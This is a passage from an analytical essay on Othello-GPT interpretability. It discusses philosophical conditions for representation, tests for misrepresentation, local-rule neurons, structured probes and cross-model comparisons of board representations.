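The choice of feature also depends partly on how the network uses it. If a later part of the network computes the force by dividing by the neuron's value, that value must be r², and replacing it with r would give the wrong force. Researchers can find the parts of the network that use a feature and check which form they require. In Othello-GPT, neuron 1393 responds to the same pattern of "yours" and "mine" whether Black or White is to move. This is evidence for relative coding that doesn't depend on which description people find natural.

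### Harding's three conditions

A philosophical account of representation can make this idea more precise. Researchers often assume that networks perform language tasks by representing linguistic properties, and Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, asks what that assumption amounts to. She gives three conditions for a pattern of activations to represent a property:

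- **Information.** The pattern carries information about the property.
- **Use.** The system uses that information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation.** The pattern can misrepresent the property.

Here is how the first two apply to Othello-GPT:

| Property of a square | Information in the residual stream | Use in choosing moves |
|---|---|---|
| Empty or occupied | Yes, and a linear probe can read it | Yes, since erasing a disc changes the moves correctly |
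| Whose disc it holds | Yes, and a linear probe can read it | Yes, since changing the owner changes the moves correctly |
| Colour of its disc | Yes, in the combination of owner and turn | No evidence |

The information condition is easy to meet. Even the move list meets it, since it carries complete information about the board, but few would say that it represents the colour of D4 in any interesting sense. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) places the condition in a long philosophical tradition in which smoke carries information about fire and thermometers about temperature, and uses Othello-GPT to show why probes matter to such theories.

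The philosopher Fred Dretske holds that a state can carry the information that D3 is white only if D3 really is white. Information in this sense is never false, so a theory that equated it with representation couldn't account for misrepresentation. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* notes that other notions of information don't have this consequence. A probe's accuracy measures a statistical relationship, which can hold across thousands of games and still be misleading in a particular one.

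The use condition is the main reason to distinguish ownership from colour, because nobody has found a part of the network that depends on colour.

Harding's third condition is more controversial. *Representation in large language models* (2025) traces it to an idea she shares with the philosopher Nicholas Shea, that representation should explain why a system succeeds and misrepresentation why it fails. The paper leaves the condition out of its list, on the grounds that representation and misrepresentation don't explain anything on their own. That may be right as a matter of definition, but the condition suggests a useful test for Othello-GPT. If the network relies on its internal board, some of its illegal moves should be legal on that board when it differs from the real one.

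### When would the network be wrong about a square?

Suppose a probe reads D3 as "yours" when the disc is "mine". The network may have represented the disc incorrectly, or the probe may have misread the network. The network's moves can help us tell which.

1. Find positions where the probe gets a square wrong and where that square affects which moves are legal.
2. List the legal moves on the true board and on the board that the probe reports.
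3. Compare both lists with the network's top-ranked moves. If the network is wrong about the square, its moves should fit the probe's board. If only the probe is wrong, they should fit the true one.
4. Edit the activations to give the square its true state. If the network was wrong, this should correct its moves.

There should be plenty of positions to try. A probe that gets 0.4% of squares wrong makes 64 × 0.004 ≈ 0.26 mistakes per position, which would be about 15,000 in a set as large as the one Garg used to check for legal moves. None of the Othello studies discussed here reports this comparison.

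In some positions, Nanda and colleagues' probes never found a fully correct board, although the network's moves were legal. These cases don't settle whether the network represents the board. The probes may have misread it, the mistakes may have been on squares that didn't affect which moves were legal at the time, or the network may have relied on simpler rules.

The late game, when the probes are less accurate, is a good place to test this. Cao and colleagues measured the total probability that Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves, averaged over 1,000 games. It rises as the game goes on and reaches 7.1% at move 58. If misrepresentation explains these errors, that probability should go mainly to moves that would be legal on the wrongly decoded board.

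Forfeited turns offer another test because the network has to infer them. If it missed one, it would swap "mine" and "yours" on every occupied square and choose moves for the wrong player. Garg's results suggest this is rare, but it would be worth checking whether the few illegal moves right after a forfeited turn are usually legal for the other player. If they are, one mistake about whose turn it is has made the network's whole board wrong.

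A third possibility is that the labels for these positions are wrong. Nanda and colleagues describe labelling black discs as "mine" on odd-numbered moves and white discs as "mine" on even-numbered ones. After a forfeited turn, this gives every disc the wrong owner until the next forfeit. Even if the network followed the game correctly and the probe read it correctly, both would seem to be wrong about every disc. Some of the 0.4% error could come from this.

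An experimenter who edits the board causes misrepresentation deliberately, since the network then outputs moves that may be illegal in the real game. This meets Harding's condition, but somewhat artificially. A mistake the network made by itself would be more convincing, because the experimenter would not have chosen it.

### Could it represent only the legal moves?

Othello-GPT is trained only to predict legal moves, and many different boards allow exactly the same legal moves. A network could treat all of these boards as a single state and still predict legal moves perfectly, but it would then represent less than the full board.

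Othello-GPT clearly keeps more information about the board than the set of legal moves, which leaves most discs undetermined. Linear probes can read almost the whole board from the network's activations, even after the last layer, where the network only has to turn them into scores for the next move.

A weaker version of the idea fits the evidence better. Rofin and colleagues' results suggest that the network may represent the whole board but more reliably represent the parts that matter for the next move.

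Cao and colleagues provide some further evidence that the network keeps more than the legal moves. They divided illegal moves into those on occupied squares, those on empty squares that outflank nothing, and those that would be legal only for the other player. Linear probes could distinguish legal moves from illegal ones and tell the three kinds of illegal move apart. If the network recorded only which moves are legal, we would not expect its activations to distinguish empty squares where only the opponent could play from other empty squares where the mover can't.

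This isn't conclusive, because a probe might predict where the opponent can play from simpler cues, such as how many of the mover's discs are nearby. It would help to know how well a linear probe could do the same task from the true board instead of the network's activations.

#### The same board by two routes

A more direct test uses two sequences of moves that lead to the same position with the same player to move. The legal moves are then identical, so a network that bases its predictions on the board should make much the same predictions in both cases.

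According to Cao and colleagues, Vafa and colleagues found that the version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games fails this kind of test. It accepts a move after one opening but rejects it after another that leads to the same board. When Vafa and colleagues replaced a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, most of the games it then produced were invalid. The version trained on random legal games didn't show these problems.

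The first result could occur even if the network represents the board. The championship network learned to predict what people play, and the order of moves may reveal something about the players. A low probability can also mean that a legal move is bad. The invalid games are harder to explain this way, because they suggest that the network stops representing the position correctly when play becomes unusual.

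Cao and colleagues infer that a network can predict legal moves almost perfectly, and have its board decoded almost perfectly, while probably relying on memorised patterns. The championship network is a weak example because neither its move predictions nor its decoded board came close to perfect in Li and colleagues' tests. The results are a good reason not to conclude that it represents the board reliably, but they don't apply to the network trained on random games, which did much better on all of these measures.

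### Is a bag of local rules less than a board?

In the 2024 post *OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics*, Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues reported that many of the network's neurons follow simple local rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* describes a neuron in the second layer that marks B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs" if the last move was A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. Neurons in later layers detect patterns that make a particular move legal. These findings could suggest that the network has a large collection of tricks and no real model of the game.

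*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* looked for such rules systematically by training a decision tree for each neuron. Each tree predicts its neuron's activation from the answers to up to four yes-or-no questions about the state of the squares, the last move and the discs that move flipped. In the sixth of the eight layers, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons.

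For the neurons that the trees explained well, the researchers then replaced the activations with the trees' predictions. The network still predicted legal moves accurately, but its performance dropped sharply when they replaced the same neurons' activations with their averages.

For each playable square, they also chose two patterns that can make a move there legal and switched off the neurons that respond to the first. If those neurons implement the first pattern, the square's probability should drop mainly when that pattern makes the move legal.

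| Effect on the square's probability | First pattern present | Second pattern present |
|---|---|---|
| Average drop | 0.057 | 0.031 |
| Cases falling below 1% of the original probability | 5.8% | 1.5% |
| Cases falling below 10% of the original probability | 28.7% | 9.4% |

The effect is clear but incomplete. The paper's abstract reports that it is 5 to 10 times stronger for the targeted patterns, but this holds only on some measures, and only after leaving out the 12 playable squares around the centre. In most cases the network still gave the move a substantial probability, so other parts of the network must contribute to the prediction.

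#### The legal moves are themselves a list of patterns

These results are weaker evidence against a board representation than the word "heuristics" suggests, because the test for a legal move in Othello is itself a finite list of local patterns. Each pattern is a straight line made up of an empty square, then one or more opposing discs, then one of the mover's own discs.

A pattern covers L squares in a line, where L is between 3 and 8. There are 16(9 − L) such lines along the rows and columns and 2(9 − L)² along the diagonals, and each can run in either direction. The total is

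Σ [32(9 − L) + 4(9 − L)²] = 672 + 364 = 1,036

Of these patterns, 76 can never fit because they start on one of the four centre squares, which are never empty. This leaves 960, and a move is legal exactly when at least one of them fits. A single MLP layer has 2,048 hidden units, enough to give each pattern its own. Such a layer would look like a bag of local rules and would also implement the official rule perfectly.

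The patterns also need the states of the squares as inputs. The researchers' trees did about as well when trained on what linear probes read from the network's activations as when trained on the true board. This fits the idea that these neurons use a board state that earlier layers computed.

#### Rules that build the board

The rules for working out who owns each disc are a more serious problem. The rule about A4 isn't part of Othello. A4 might have been legal because of a different line, and B4 might already have belonged to the player who made the move. The move would then flip nothing along this line, and C4 might still belong to the other player. The neuron would mark C4 incorrectly unless other neurons corrected it.

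A board built from guesses like this is an approximation, though a very good one for ordinary random games. How the network arrives at the board is a separate question from whether it has one. If its later layers read each square's state from the same place, however the earlier layers computed it, they use a board, even if it is sometimes wrong. The guesses should matter most in unusual positions, where several might fail together, so those would be good positions to check for misrepresentation.

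The method also limits the evidence for local rules. A tree with four questions can fully specify only patterns with at most two outflanked discs, which make up 532 of the 960 patterns. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* also cites work by Maar on circuits that carry changes of ownership across many moves and don't fit such rules at all. More than half of the neurons in the sixth layer still have no good explanation.

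### More than 64 separate squares?

The network could instead represent more than ordinary probes can show. A standard probe's 64 classifiers would work just as well if the network stored the squares as unrelated facts, with no information about which squares are next to each other.

*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) draws a related distinction between finding a concept, such as "cat", and finding a proposition that combines concepts, such as "the cat sat on the mat". "There is a black disc on E4" is a proposition in this sense. Standard methods need a separate probe for each proposition. The paper describes newer probes that instead look for how a network binds concepts together, so that the same concepts can appear in many propositions.

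#### A probe with separate squares and states

Lee and colleagues applied this idea to Othello-GPT with their more constrained probe. It turns the activations into a small grid of numbers, B, and combines this grid with its vectors for the squares, r, and for the states, f. The score for square s being in state c is

score(s, c) = r_sᵀ B f_c

The version that matched the ordinary linear probe's accuracy had 52 numbers in each square's vector and 2 in each state's.

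Lee and colleagues checked whether the original linear probe was simply easy to compress. They approximated its weights with a standard method that doesn't separate squares from states. With as many parameters as the new probe, this version was only 85% accurate, and it needed about 50% more parameters to reach 99%. The probes differ less in how many weighted sums of the activations they use. The new probe uses 52 × 2 = 104, and the compressed linear probe needed 120. Much of the reduction in parameters therefore comes from how the new probe combines these sums.

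About 60% of the vectors closest to a square's vector belonged to squares next to it on the board, although nothing in the probe's design specifies which squares are neighbours. Lee and colleagues also measured how well the distance between two squares, in rows and columns, predicts the similarity of their vectors. They compared the result with those from two probes that didn't use Othello-GPT's activations.

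| What the probe learned from | Variation in similarity explained by distance |
|---|---|
| Othello-GPT's activations | 0.54 |
| Real boards, with a random vector for each combination of square and state | 0.24 |
| Boards with randomly chosen states | 0.03 |

The middle row matters because neighbouring squares in real games tend to have related contents, and a probe can pick up some of the board's shape from this alone. The activations add a good deal more, which suggests that Othello-GPT's representation reflects how the squares are arranged. Training 64 separate classifiers can't reveal this.

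Lee and colleagues also used the probe to edit the network's representation of the board, and the network's moves changed to match almost without error, even when they edited several squares at once. This doesn't show that the network itself separates squares from states, because the directions implied by the new probe are very close to those of the ordinary linear probe, so similar edits should have similar effects. They explicitly decline to claim that the network uses this structure. Showing that it does would require finding a part of the network that reads the square and the state separately. Until someone finds one, the separation could come from the probe, as the distinction between black and white probably did in 2022.

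#### Comparing networks without board labels

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) tried to avoid labels altogether. They trained seven kinds of language model on Othello games and tested whether the models had learned similar representations. If different networks learn the same structure without anyone labelling it, the experimenter can't have imposed it.

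They took the final hidden vectors F₁ and F₂ of two models and looked for a linear map W that makes WF₁ as close as possible to F₂. In the supervised version, they paired the models' vectors for the same point in the same game. In the unsupervised version, they worked without these pairs. They trained a second network to identify which model each vector came from, and trained W to increase that network's errors.

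After mapping, the average cosine similarity was between 69.2% and 93.1% with supervision and between 72.6% and 97.2% without it, where 100% means that the vectors point in the same direction. Yuan and Søgaard consider this much stronger evidence for a model of the Othello board than the earlier probes. In their abstract, they also report up to 99% accuracy in "unsupervised grounding", but no figure in their table of similarities matches this.

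The similarities show that the models have something in common, but I don't think they show that it is the board. The models learned from the same kind of games and produce the same kind of output, so their final vectors might be similar because they all encode the last move, the length of the game or the likely next moves. The table of similarities includes no untrained networks for comparison.

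A more serious problem is that the models in this comparison had trained on only 20,000 games. After training on that many random games, models of these kinds still chose an illegal move between 26.8% and 37.8% of the time, so what the compared models shared is very unlikely to have been an accurate board.

Yuan and Søgaard also compared the vectors that the models use for different moves. In their examples, the vector closest to that of the model's preferred move belongs to a neighbouring square. This is better evidence that a network can learn the layout of the board without seeing it, and it agrees with what Lee and colleagues found. However, a few examples are much weaker evidence than a comparison across all pairs of squares.

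In a stronger version of the experiment, one could train a probe on the first network, map a second network's vectors into the first one's space without using labels, and test whether the probe still decodes the board correctly. Success would show that the structure the networks share includes the board.

### Understanding the board in unfamiliar terms

In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) proposes a deliberately modest philosophical notion, "systematic understanding", that could apply to machines as well as people. It covers both the unfamiliar coding and the local rules. On this account, a system understands a property of a target if it has an internal model that tracks real regularities in the target, stable "bridge principles" connect the model to the target, and the model supports reliable predictions.

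Othello-GPT is one of his four main examples. The bridge principles connect each word in the vocabulary to a square, and the activations to the state of the board. He uses the probes' accuracy to show that the network tracks the board, and the edits to show that its predictions depend on it. He concludes that Othello-GPT has a systematic understanding of the game and the state of the board.

Freeborn treats "mine" and "yours" as a coordinate system that fits the game's symmetries better than "black" and "white" do. He calls this kind of mismatch between a network's variables and ours "symbolic misalignment", and considers Othello a mild case. His view is close to the first reading of the relative coding, that the network represents the board in its own terms.

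However, Freeborn's account allows the bridge principles to use either coding, which hides the difference between the two readings. A bridge from the activations to black and white has to combine ownership with whose turn it is, so it does part of the computation. An elaborate enough bridge could turn a bare list of moves into a board, as an overly powerful probe could. Freeborn's remarks on probes could help answer this problem. He points out that probes are investigators' tools, not part of the network, and that a linear probe can succeed only if the network has already organised the information as a separate variable. If we prefer the bridge that does the least computation, we should describe the network's board as "mine", "yours" and "empty".

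He also argues that deep networks tend to have a "fractured" understanding, with many pieces that work locally and few principles that apply everywhere. He borrows the philosopher of science Ioannis Votsis's distinction between unified theories, in which evidence for one part supports the others, and "monstrous" theories, which combine unrelated claims. Othello-GPT's local rules might seem to make it monstrous.

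For legal moves, I think the network is more unified than that. Whether a move is legal depends only on the 21 to 25 squares in line with it, although Freeborn writes that it depends on the discs across the entire board. Each rule can therefore be local, but the rules are connected because they depend on the same squares. Giving one disc to the other player can make some moves legal and others illegal along several lines at once, and the network usually gets all of these changes right, even on boards that could never have appeared in training. There would be no reason for unrelated responses to particular sequences of moves to change together like this.

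The rules that flip discs may be more fractured. The neuron for A4 deals with one move along one line, and the network could have learned good rules for some lines and poor ones for others. Measuring the probes' errors separately for each line and each number of flipped discs would help test this. If the network had learned something close to a general rule, the errors should depend mainly on how many discs a move flips, and mirror-image lines should have similar error rates.
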